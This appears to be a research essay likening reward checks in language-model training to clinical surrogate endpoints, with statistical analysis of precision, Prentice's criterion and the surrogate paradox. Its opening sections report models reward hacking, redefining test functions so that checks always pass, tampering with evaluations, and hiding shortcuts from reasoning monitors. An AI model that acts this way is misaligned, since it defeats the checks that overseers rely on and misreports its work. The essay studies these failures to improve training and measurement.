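Training can also have effects that no test on the training tasks would detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, reported that models that had learned to cheat in coding environments also misbehaved in other settings, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce the experiments with open models and training code. A range of models consistently learned to cheat across different training settings. Their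 wider misbehaviour was egregious in some evaluations, but the rates were neither high nor consistent across all of them.

*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of cheating instead of letting them discover it through rewards. After training on tasks where cheating did minor harm, the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After training only on tasks without oversight, the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which probably helped the cheating carry over. The experiment does not show how much cheating would spread from reinforcement learning on an imperfect test suite, where only some of the rewarded attempts are cheats.

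### The treatment alters the measurement

In the BOLERO-2 trial, the breast cancer drug everolimus lengthened progression-free survival by 6.5 months but did not lengthen overall survival. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* suggests that the drug may have distorted the measurement. When a patient leaves such a trial before their tumour has grown, the analysis stops counting them from that point. If side effects led more patients to leave the everolimus group, and those patients tended to be frailer or to have more aggressive cancers, the remaining patients would have made the drug look better than it was. The trial did not confirm this explanation.

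A policy can interfere with its check more directly. In Python, defining a function replaces any earlier function of the same name. If the trainer loads a function that runs the tests and then runs the policy's code in the same process, that code can define a function with the same name that always reports success. The real tests then never run, so their quality doesn't matter. Amazon's agent did something similar when it used a configuration file to get past its tests.

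In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, collected cases of finished models tampering with evaluations or cheating on them in other ways. The research group METR saw models modify tests or scoring code, and find the answers that evaluators used to check the models' work. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly, so every pass had to come from cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. These results show that models can and do exploit their checks, but not how much of this behaviour comes from training.

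Training can also make monitoring less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

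Anyone relying on the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. If shortcuts increased in line with the features of the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

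Reasoning may become misleading even when training does not target it directly. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open reproduction of the Anthropic experiments, added a common penalty that discourages the policy from drifting away from its original version. Models trained with this penalty still learned to cheat, but in their written reasoning they appeared to be solving the problem properly.

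### Which routes better tests can close

Better tests are most useful when the old ones cover only part of the specification. Given a wrong patch and a reference fix, it is usually possible to write a test that only the reference fix passes. Rajan's pipeline did this for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the coding agent's data. But it wrote each test after finding the wrong patch, whereas a developer preparing a suite before training has to anticipate the error.

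A stronger judge is less likely to credit an answer for surface features or half-met criteria. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the number of wrongly credited criteria fell to about a seventh. Yet even with the stronger judge, models that compared whole answers without a rubric preferred the answers the policy gave before training. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, and a more accurate judge cannot enforce a requirement that the rubric omits.

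Testing on new inputs can expose code written for particular inputs, if the policy cannot predict the new ones. One patch in the coding agent's data checked for the seeds the test used to generate random numbers and returned answers from a table. Stricter tests may worsen the opposite problem, where a correct attempt fails, because fixing that requires a check that accepts every valid form of the answer.

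Adding tests does not help if the policy can overwrite them. The remedy is to run the tests where the policy's code cannot reach them or change their results. Rajan cites a project that repeatedly attacked and repaired checks inside an isolated sandbox. This reduced the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks on a benchmark of terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. Monitors of written reasoning need to be kept separate from the reward instead, because they become less trustworthy once their verdicts affect it.

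Harm outside the training tasks is the hardest to address with better tests. Stricter tests may prevent some of it, because a policy that cannot pass by cheating has less opportunity to learn to cheat. But to find out whether they did, we have to evaluate the model on other tasks, just as researchers had to count deaths to discover that torcetrapib was harmful.

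## Prentice's criterion: does a pass mean the same after training?

If a drug harms patients in a way the surrogate doesn't measure, a good surrogate reading predicts a good outcome less reliably in patients who take the drug than in patients who don't. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice turned this idea into the first formal test for surrogates. Among patients with the same reading, the outcome must not depend on the treatment. Applied to training, this means that passing attempts must be as likely to be correct after training as before, and the same must hold for failing attempts.

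A check can satisfy Prentice's rule even as its pass rate climbs to 100% and correctness stalls well below that. It can also break the rule when its pass rate tracks correctness perfectly.

### The definition and the criteria

Clinical trials usually test the null hypothesis that a treatment has no effect. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) therefore defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of "no effect on the measurement" is also a valid test of "no effect on the outcome". The treatment must change the surrogate if and only if it changes the outcome. The definition covers only whether there is an effect, because Prentice thought a rule about its size would be much harder to apply. It also applies only to the treatments being compared, so a measurement that qualifies for blood pressure drugs may not qualify for cholesterol drugs.

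Prentice then gave conditions that a researcher can examine in data. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. The main condition, now usually called Prentice's criterion, is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Under Prentice's criterion, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, so P(T | S) must differ from P(T). *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists two more conditions, that the treatment affects the surrogate and that it affects the outcome.

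Prentice's example shows how demanding the main condition is. Counting deaths in trials of breast cancer screening takes years, so researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women inside it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening the definition makes the first requirement easier to meet and the second harder.

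In training, Z is whether an attempt comes from the policy before or after training, S is pass or fail, and T is correct or wrong. The criterion becomes two equations:

P(correct | pass) before training = P(correct | pass) after training

P(correct | fail) before training = P(correct | fail) after training

The first equation means that the precision of a pass stays constant. The second matters whenever a check rejects some correct attempts.

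If both equations hold, a developer can label one sample of attempts before training and convert every later pass rate into a correctness rate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in *The Surrogate Index* to estimate the effect of a Californian job training programme on employment over nine years from data on the first six quarters. They point out that the method also assumes comparability, which means that the link between surrogate and outcome must be the same in the experiment as in the data used to establish it. A developer who labels attempts at one set of tasks and trains on another relies on both comparability and Prentice's criterion.

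### When the check's error rates stay fixed

Take a policy that is correct 40% of the time, and a check that passes 95% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones, so that Youden's J is 0.85. Out of 100 attempts:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Wrong | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The precision of a pass is 38/44, or 86.4%. Of the failing attempts, 2/56, or 3.6%, are correct.

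Suppose that training raises correctness to 70% and leaves both error rates unchanged. Out of 100 attempts, 66.5 of the 70 correct ones pass on average, as do 3 of the 30 wrong ones. The pass rate is therefore 69.5%, up 25.5 points. This increase is exactly J times the 30-point rise in correctness, so the pass rate is a very good guide to the improvement.

Yet Prentice's criterion fails. Precision has gone from 86.4% to 95.7% (66.5/69.5), and the share of failing attempts that are correct has gone from 3.6% to 11.5% (3.5/30.5). Bayes' rule explains why:

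odds of correct given a pass = (pass rate among correct ÷ pass rate among wrong) × odds of correct overall

Training multiplied the overall odds of correctness by 3.5, from 40:60 to 70:30. With fixed error rates, the ratio in brackets stays at 9.5, so the odds among passing attempts also rise by a factor of 3.5. The odds among failing attempts rise by the same factor. If correctness changes while a check's error rates stay fixed, the check can meet Prentice's criterion only if it never errs or always errs.

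The conflict comes from the direction of cause and effect. Prentice had in mind a treatment that changes the surrogate, which then changes the outcome, as when a drug lowers blood pressure and so prevents strokes. A check works more like a diagnostic test. A program's correctness largely determines whether it passes, and passing does not affect its correctness.

### Do the criteria match the definition?

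The fixed-error check fails the criterion but meets Prentice's definition. When J is above zero and the error rates are constant, the pass rate changes if and only if correctness changes, so a test for a change in one is a valid test for a change in the other.

This contradicts Buyse and Molenberghs, who write that Prentice's criteria are both necessary and sufficient for a valid surrogate when the surrogate has only two values, such as pass and fail. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) repeats the claim. But the 1998 proof assumes the main criterion and derives the definition from it, which establishes only sufficiency. The fixed-error check is a counterexample to necessity. A developer who finds that precision has changed during training therefore cannot conclude that the pass rate has stopped being informative.

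Sufficiency has its own limit. Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, shows that the main criterion guarantees one inference only. If the treatment affects the outcome, it must also affect the surrogate, but it can affect the surrogate without affecting the outcome. For a pass/fail check this gap closes as soon as passing attempts are more often correct than failing ones, because correctness then has to move in the same direction as the pass rate. (It also rules out the surrogate paradox, in which more passes come with fewer correct answers.)

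When a surrogate has three or more values, a treatment can change its distribution without changing the share of patients who have the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs give an artificial example in which the surrogate has three levels, and 20%, 50% and 80% of the patients at those levels have the outcome. The treatment moves many patients from the middle level to the two extremes, but 56% of patients have the outcome in both groups.

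This matters for rewards that give partial credit. Suppose a program that passes half of its tests earns half a point but is never correct. If training turns programs that pass no tests into programs that pass half, the average reward rises and correctness doesn't, but Prentice's criterion still holds. Prentice knew of the problem and excluded treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly. That exclusion is reasonable for most drugs, but training on partial credit directly rewards the policy for collecting half points.

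### The proportion explained

Testing the criterion in a trial runs into a statistical difficulty. A researcher compares patients with the same surrogate reading and looks for a remaining effect of the treatment. Finding one counts against the surrogate, but failing to find one may only mean that the trial was too small. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, proposed to estimate how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

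proportion explained = 1 − (effect adjusted for the surrogate ÷ unadjusted effect)

A value of 1 means that no treatment effect remains among patients with the same reading. Freedman and colleagues tried the measure on a trial of the cholesterol drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men. The drug's effect on heart disease was −0.261 on the log-odds scale, and −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol levels one year into the trial. Cholesterol therefore explained half of the effect, a value of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for this value ran from 0.07 to 5.91.

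An interval that wide is useless, and a value of 591% shows that the measure isn't a proportion, since it exceeds 100% whenever the adjustment reverses the direction of the effect. Freedman and colleagues calculated that a useful estimate requires an unadjusted effect at least about four times its standard error. Buyse and Molenberghs replied that a researcher with such a strong result on the true outcome no longer needs a surrogate.

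Sample size is less of a problem in training, where it is easy to generate many attempts. With 1,000 accurately labelled, independent attempts before training and 1,000 after, a rise in correctness from 40% to 70% is 14 standard errors from zero. But the proportion explained can be misleading even with unlimited data. In the fixed-error example, training multiplies the odds of being correct by 3.5 overall, and by the same factor among passing attempts and among failing attempts. The adjusted effect therefore equals the unadjusted one, so the proportion explained is zero even though the pass rate tracks correctness perfectly.

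The proportion explained also depends on the scale. The definition in *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* uses differences in average outcomes instead of log odds. The proportion explained for the same check is 72% if we compare attempts with the same verdict before and after training and weight them by the pass rate before training.

Buyse and Molenberghs recommended two other numbers: the ratio of the treatment's effect on the outcome to its effect on the surrogate, and the association between surrogate and outcome within each treatment group. The ratio is closer to what a developer needs. In the fixed-error example, using simple differences, it is 30/25.5, or about 1.18 points of correctness for each point of pass rate. A single training run doesn't show whether the next run will have the same ratio, which is a question of validity across many treatments.

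### When training only reweights attempts

Prentice's criterion does hold exactly under a different idealisation of training. Consider a single task, and suppose that training can only make existing attempts more or less likely, according to their reward:

new probability of an attempt = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ N

Here N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The resulting policy maximizes a common training objective, the average reward minus β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Using the formula, we can rewrite the objective as a constant minus β times the policy's divergence from the distribution the formula gives, which reaches its minimum of zero when the two match. A small β means a weak penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

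With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, every passing attempt gets the same multiplier, w = exp(1/β), and every failing attempt gets a multiplier of 1. In the starting table, the 38 correct and 6 wrong passing attempts become 38w and 6w. The precision of a pass is then

38w / (38w + 6w) = 38/44 = 86.4%

Both w and N cancel, and the same argument works for any starting numbers. The relative probabilities of failing attempts don't change, so 2/56 of them are still correct. Both of Prentice's equations hold for every value of β.

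Correctness now depends on the pass rate alone:

share correct = 0.036 + 0.828 × pass rate

The second number is the difference between 86.4% and 3.6%. As β approaches zero, the pass rate approaches 100% and correctness approaches 86.4%. Correctness can't go higher because the policy ends up producing only passing attempts, in their original proportions, and 6 of every 44 of those were wrong from the start.

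| | Start | Fixed errors | Reweighting, same pass rate | Reweighting, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 44% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 100% |
| Correct | 40% | 70% | 61.1% | 86.4% |
| Precision of a pass | 86.4% | 95.7% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Correct among failing attempts | 3.6% | 11.5% | 3.6% | none left |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 24.4% | 100% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0 |

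A pass rate of 69.5% can therefore mean that 70% of attempts are correct in a fixed-error run or 61.1% in a reweighting run. A developer who assumes constant precision in the first case underestimates progress by about 9 points, and one who assumes constant error rates in the second overestimates it by the same amount. With fixed error rates, the pass rate cannot exceed 95%, the share of correct attempts that the check accepts, so a higher pass rate would prove that the error rates had changed.

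When training multiplies the weight of passing attempts by w, the false positive rate becomes 6w/(6w + 54). It reaches 53% when w is 10 and 92% when w is 100, even though correctness rises to 77% and then 85%. The rate rises because training makes wrong attempts that fail the check rarer, so most of the remaining wrong attempts are ones that pass. Wrong attempts overall fall from 60 in 100 to about 15. A team that monitored only the false positive rate could easily mistake this for reward hacking.

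For correctness to fall under reweighting, J must have been negative at the start. The slope of 0.828 in the formula above is always equal to

J × c(1 − c) / (q(1 − q))

where c is the starting share of correct attempts and q is the starting pass rate. Everything other than J is positive, so the slope has the same sign as J. Suppose a check passed 30% of correct attempts and 50% of wrong ones, giving a J of −0.2. From the same start of 40% correct, the precision of a pass would be 12/42, and full reweighting would drag correctness down to 28.6%.

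Pure reweighting also cannot change the sign of J during training. In the original example, the odds of passing are 171 times as high for a correct attempt as for a wrong one, and w cancels out of that ratio too. On a single task with a pass/fail reward, pure reweighting therefore cannot first raise correctness and then lower it. If correctness on a task peaks and then declines during a real run, training is doing more than reweighting.

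### The same ceiling in repeated sampling

In the limit, the reweighted policy is simply the starting policy restricted to attempts that pass. There is another way to get the same distribution without any training, which is to keep sampling attempts from the starting policy until one passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending up with a correct answer after at most n attempts at one task:

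precision × (1 − (1 − pass rate)ⁿ)

For the starting policy above, this is 38% with one attempt, 59% with two, 82% with five and 86.1% with ten. One attempt gives 38% instead of 40% because the two correct attempts that fail the checks are never submitted. More attempts make it more likely that at least one passes, but the chance that a passing attempt is correct stays the same.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made the ceiling well known. At the time, some researchers hoped weak models could match strong ones by retrying until the unit tests passed. The study sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using the original tests as the check and a much larger suite to judge correctness. Weaker models had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of their passing programs were correct.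 For some, precision was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model, so no number of retries could have brought them up to that accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm from false positives. A program that fails its tests wastes some time, but a wrong program that passes may end up in use. In the example here, 38 correct programs pass for every 6 wrong ones, so accepting passes is a net loss if a wrong program does more than 6.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The same applies to a reweighted policy, whose false positives increase from 6 to 13.6 per 100 attempts even as its total errors fall. In the experiments, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer when false positives were penalized, because the problems that needed many attempts were the hard ones, where a pass was least reliable.

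Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the score that counts as a pass. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this case using the judge's ROC curve, which plots the pass rate among correct attempts against the pass rate among wrong ones at every threshold. According to the conference version (Dorner et al., 2026), the shape of this curve completely determines the accuracy of resampling on a given problem. Resampling until an attempt clears a threshold is more accurate than picking the highest-scoring attempt for the same amount of computing, but with unlimited computing both reach the same accuracy. Results with a few samples generally cannot predict that final accuracy, which depends on the judge's behavior at its very highest scores.

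Reweighting with a scored reward has the same limit. As β approaches zero, the formula shifts all its weight to the attempts with the top score, so correctness approaches the share of those attempts that are correct. If the judge gives its highest scores to confident but wrong answers, correctness can rise at first and then fall, even though training only reweights attempts.

Asking a judge again, or adding more judges, doesn't necessarily raise the ceiling. Iyengar shows that majority voting lowers it whenever voting increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. If a check already accepts 95% of correct attempts, voting can increase that rate by a factor of at most 1.05, so the ceiling drops if voting pushes the false positive rate from 10% to anything above 10.5%. This happens in practice because judges accept some of the same wrong answers.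 On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted the same third of the wrong answers, and voting lowered the attainable precision, though it did not do so on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Why real training departs from reweighting

Real runs train on thousands of tasks, and pooling the results can hide what happens on each one. Suppose the policy makes equal numbers of attempts at an easy task, where 80% pass with a precision of 95%, and a hard task, where 10% pass with a precision of 50%, and that no failing attempt is correct. At the start, most passes come from the easy task, and the pooled precision is 90%. After full reweighting, every attempt at either task passes, and the pooled precision falls to 72.5%. Yet a pass on each task is as likely to be correct as it was before, and the share of all attempts that are correct has risen from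 40.5% to 72.5%.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel rejected a growing share of the credit newly awarded by a weak judge. The policy may have learned to exploit the weak judge's errors or, more innocently, later gains may have come from harder criteria on which the judge was always less reliable. Tracking precision separately for each task or criterion would help distinguish these explanations.

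Pooling can also make results look better than they are. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a population in which Prentice's criterion holds exactly and a treatment improves the average outcome by 3 percentage points, but leaves 23.5% of individuals worse off. In reinforcement learning, the closest thing to an individual is a task, since the policy attempts the same task before and after training. The criterion can therefore hold on average even if the policy has become worse at many tasks.

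A more basic departure is that the policy has one set of weights for all tasks, not a separate probability for every attempt, so an update that makes a passing attempt more likely on one task also changes what the policy does on others. Training is meant to have this wider effect, and developers who fine-tune a model on solutions that passed a filter expect it to improve on new problems. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), models fine-tuned this way performed well on downstream tests. They did about as well, and sometimes better, when a language-model judge rather than unit tests chose the solutions, although the two filters selected only partly overlapping sets.

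Carry-over from other tasks breaks Prentice's criterion by raising or lowering precision. If the policy learns on other tasks to handle empty inputs properly, more of its attempts at this task are correct, including many that would have passed anyway because no test used an empty input. Precision then rises, as in the fixed-error case. If the policy instead learns to write code that recognises test inputs, precision falls.

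The reweighting formula also only multiplies the starting policy's probabilities, so an attempt that policy would never produce stays at zero, and one with a probability of one in ten billion needs a multiplier in the billions before it matters. Real training reaches such attempts in stages. It makes an approach more common, which makes variations on it more likely, and then rewards the variations that pass the check, including false positives like those Huang and colleagues' policy produced.

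Even on a single task with a fixed list of attempts, ordinary gradient steps don't follow the formula. If the policy had one adjustable score per attempt, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, the average update to each score would be the attempt's advantage times its current probability. Passing attempts that are already common would therefore become more likely relative to rare ones, whereas the formula would keep their ratio constant. If the most common way to pass is wrong, precision falls even if the policy finds no new ways to pass.

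Fixed error rates are also unrealistic. Iyengar compared models of different ability on three sets of programming problems and found that the unit tests accepted a larger share of the wrong programs when a stronger model had written them. Programs that pass are still more likely to be correct when they come from stronger models, since those models write fewer wrong programs. But as a policy improves during training, its wrong programs are likely to pass more often, so its pass rate will tend to overstate its progress if the developer estimates correctness from passes using error rates measured at the start.

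Manyara and colleagues, writing about medical trials, describe Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. The two probabilities are still worth measuring during training because they show whether a pass is becoming better or worse evidence of correctness. The starting precision of 86.4% is neither an upper nor a lower limit for a real run. A policy that learns a sound method from other tasks can exceed it, and one that finds a reliable way to pass without solving the problem can reach a 100% pass rate with no correct attempts.

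## When more passes come with fewer correct answers

A drug can improve a surrogate measure associated with better outcomes and still leave patients worse off. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. The equivalent in training is that the pass rate rises while correctness falls, even though passing attempts are still more likely to be correct than failing ones. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy whose score on a weak check reached 0.940 while its true reward, which they could compute exactly, fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

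### Why a strong correlation does not rule it out

A surrogate can correlate with the outcome among patients under one treatment, or among attempts by one policy, and still move in the opposite direction from the outcome when the treatment or policy changes. Suppose a judge awards points to answers, and before training the points equal each answer's true quality, with an average of 60. Training teaches the policy to open every answer with a confident summary, which crowds out useful detail and lowers quality by 5 points. The judge deducts those 5 points but adds 15 for the summary, so the average score rises to 70 while the average quality falls to 55. Score and quality are still perfectly correlated after training, because each answer's score is exactly 15 points above its quality.

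Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) make the same point about trials in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*. A pass/fail check is slightly safer, because a perfect positive correlation between passing and correctness would mean that the check is never wrong, so the two would have to rise and fall together. With any weaker correlation, more passes can still come with fewer correct answers.

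Chen and colleagues went beyond correlation and required that improving the surrogate itself cause better outcomes on average. They showed that the paradox can still occur, using made-up probabilities for a drug that affects survival only by changing heart rhythm. For 70% of patients, the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm from 2% to 99%, but rhythm hardly affects their survival, which is 98% without a normal rhythm and 99% with one. For the other 30%, the drug lowers the chance of a normal rhythm from 98% to 79%, and survival is 98% with a normal rhythm and zero without one. Averaged over all patients, the drug raises the chance of a normal rhythm by 62 points and a normal rhythm raises survival by 30 points, yet the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points.

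Yin and colleagues calculated how large the surrogate's effect on the outcome must be to rule out the paradox in such cases. In this example, a normal rhythm would have had to raise survival by more than 37 points. Researchers can run this test with data they could obtain, as long as an earlier study has established the size of the surrogate's effect.

That test doesn't work for training, because passing has no causal effect on correctness. The paradox in training therefore has to be defined by association, with Youden's J above zero before and after training. Prentice's criterion rules out this associational version for a pass/fail check, but Chen and colleagues found that it does not rule out the causal version.

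### Three sources of the paradox

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2013) traced the paradox to three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns them into questions to ask about any proposed surrogate: whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, whether the surrogate and the outcome might be correlated only because they share a cause, and whether the treatment might improve the surrogate in people other than those whose outcome depends on it.

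As an example of direct harm, suppose a task's tests have a time limit, many attempts fail because they are slow, and training teaches the policy to leave out input validation. More programs then finish in time and pass, but they mishandle malformed input, which the tests don't include. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that if a drug's toxicity is unrelated to its effect on the surrogate, a better surrogate can still predict longer survival, but if toxicity grows with the benefit, it may cancel the benefit. The missing validation resembles the second case because dropping more of it makes programs pass more often and also mishandle more inputs.

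What a program does determines both whether it passes the checks and whether it is correct, so the two always share a cause in training. But training can increase passes while making the behavior that leads to both less common. For example, attempts that begin by reproducing the reported bug tend to pass and be correct, because reproducing the bug helps reveal what is wrong. If the policy can read the tests, training may instead favor attempts that start from the tests without reproducing the bug, so more attempts pass but fewer address the bug.

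Chen and colleagues' drug illustrates the third source. The equivalent in training is a rise in passes on tasks where passing is weak evidence of correctness. Suppose half of all attempts are at parsing tasks with perfect tests, and half are at web-page tasks whose test results are unrelated to whether the page is correct. Training lowers correctness on the parsing tasks from 60% to 50%. On the web-page tasks, it leaves correctness at 20% but raises the pass rate from 20% to 60%. Overall, passes rise from 40% to 55% while correctness falls from 40% to 35%. Passing still looks like good evidence of correctness after training, because 56% of passing attempts are correct, compared with 9% of failing ones.

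### Where a rise in passes comes from

Simple accounting divides any change in the pass rate into a part due to correctness and a part due to changes in the check's error rates. Write c for the share of attempts that are correct, t for the true positive rate (the pass rate among correct attempts) and f for the false positive rate. The pass rate is then c × t + (1 − c) × f. Use 0 for values before training and 1 for values after it, so that J₀ = t₀ − f₀. Subtracting the starting pass rate from the final one and grouping the terms gives

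change in pass rate = J₀ × (c₁ − c₀) + (1 − c₁) × (f₁ − f₀) + c₁ × (t₁ − t₀)

With fixed error rates, only the first term remains. When the rates change, the other two terms can raise the pass rate without any gain in correctness. For example, training might teach the policy a new way to pass the check from the previous section without solving the task.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
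| Correct | 40% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 50% |
| Pass rate | 44% | 65.75% |
| Precision of a pass | 86.4% | 50.6% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The fall in correctness lowers the pass rate by 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 points. The rise in false positives raises it by 0.65 × 40 = 26 points, for a net gain of 21.75 points. J remains well above zero, so a developer who tested the check after training would find that it still separates correct attempts from wrong ones.

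If J₀ is positive, correctness has risen exactly when the pass rate has risen by more than the last two terms combined. Those terms are a weighted average of the changes in the two rates, so correctness must have improved if the pass rate rose by more than either of them did. For example, if a check's false positive and false negative rates both stay below 5%, passes can rise without correctness rising only if they rise by less than 5 points. In the table, the false positive rate rose by 40 points, so the 21.75-point gain in passes does not guarantee that correctness improved.

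The same arithmetic gives a break-even false positive rate. If the pass rate has risen to 65.75%, correctness must be above its starting 40% as long as the false positive rate is now below (65.75 − 40)/60, or 42.9%, even if every correct attempt passes. This formula is useful to a developer who has only a limit on the error rates, for example from a serious effort to fool the check. A developer who has labelled a random sample of the new policy's attempts doesn't need it, because the labels already show how many are correct.

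The limit has to hold for each task, because pooled error rates can change even when no task's error rates do. Suppose one task has weak tests that pass 90% of correct attempts and 70% of wrong ones, and another has strong tests that pass 95% and 5%. Training lowers correctness from 50% to 30% on the first task and raises it from 20% to 30% on the second. If both tasks get the same number of attempts, the overall pass rate rises from 51.5% to 54% while correctness falls from 35% to 30%. This happens because the first task's pass rate falls only 4 points when its correctness falls 20, while the second's rises 9 points when its correctness rises 10.

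Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the same problem at each moment of training. They treat training as a smooth climb in the average reward. They also assume that every correct attempt passes, so correctness equals the pass rate times precision. Correctness falls whenever precision shrinks faster, in proportion, than the pass rate grows. For example, when the pass rate rises by half, from 40% to 60%, correctness falls if precision drops by more than a third.

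They also identify two forces that determine whether precision drops. The first is that wrong attempts that pass contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all passes, so the more common they are, the more they tend to reinforce themselves. The second depends on what distinguishes correct attempts from failing ones. If the main difference is that their output matches the examples in the issue, code that copies those examples will match them even more closely, and an update that favours correct attempts will favour the copies more. This second force can also work against false positives and outweigh the first, so they don't always come to dominate.

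### A judge that is less accurate on one version

Schultzberg derives the same accounting for a language-model judge that compares two versions of a product. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the old version's correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. The new version gets 65% of its answers right, 2 points more than the old one, but the judge passes only 87% of those correct answers. The improvement adds 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 points to the measured pass rate, and the judge's lower accuracy subtracts 0.65 × 3 = 1.95, so the measured rate falls by 0.25 points.

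An error in the other direction can hide a decline. If correctness fell from 65% to 63% and the judge's false positive rate rose from 5% to 10%, the pass rate would rise by 0.15 points. A judge might favour one version because of its style, and language models are known to prefer their own text.

Running more tasks makes the biased figure more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In Schultzberg's simulation with 1,000 tasks per version, a 3-point drop in the judge's rate of recognising correct answers made a true 1.6-point gain look like a loss 58% of the time. If a developer measures a loss of 0.25 points and knows only that neither of the judge's rates differs by more than 3 points between versions, the true change could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2.

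If people label a sample of answers from both versions, the developer can estimate the judge's error rates for each and correct the result. The developer can't detect the problem from labels on the old version alone. When gains are small, as is typical late in a training run, a few points of bias are enough to determine whether the result shows an improvement or a decline.

### Comparing the same task before and after training

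In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed principal stratification, a different way to judge a surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, each patient has two potential outcomes, one under each treatment. The method groups patients by what their surrogate would be under each treatment. *Hard, harder, hardest* separates patients whose surrogate would be the same under both treatments from those whose surrogate would differ. If the surrogate is good, the treatment should have little or no effect on the outcome in the first group and some effect in the second. Frangakis and Rubin called the first requirement causal necessity, meaning that the treatment can affect the outcome only where it affects the surrogate.

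In medicine, nobody can observe these groups directly, because each patient in a standard trial receives only one of the treatments. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* that randomisation shows how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, but not which outcomes would occur together in the same person. A developer, by contrast, can keep the old policy and run both it and the new one on the same task.

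Suppose each policy makes one attempt at each of 400 tasks, with the same overall rates as in the table above. The pass rate rises from 176 tasks to 263, and correct attempts fall from 160 to 140. The results might divide like this:

| | Passes after training | Fails after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before training | 160 tasks, correct: 140 before, 118 after | 16 tasks, correct: 12 before, 4 after |
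| Failed before training | 103 tasks, correct: 5 before, 15 after | 121 tasks, correct: 3 before, 3 after |

Most of the lost correct solutions were among the 160 tasks that passed both times, where 22 disappeared without any change in the verdicts, which violates causal necessity. A developer who reviewed only the 103 newly passing tasks would find 10 more correct solutions than before and conclude that training had helped, although most of the new passes are wrong. Reviewers therefore also need to sample tasks whose verdict did not change.

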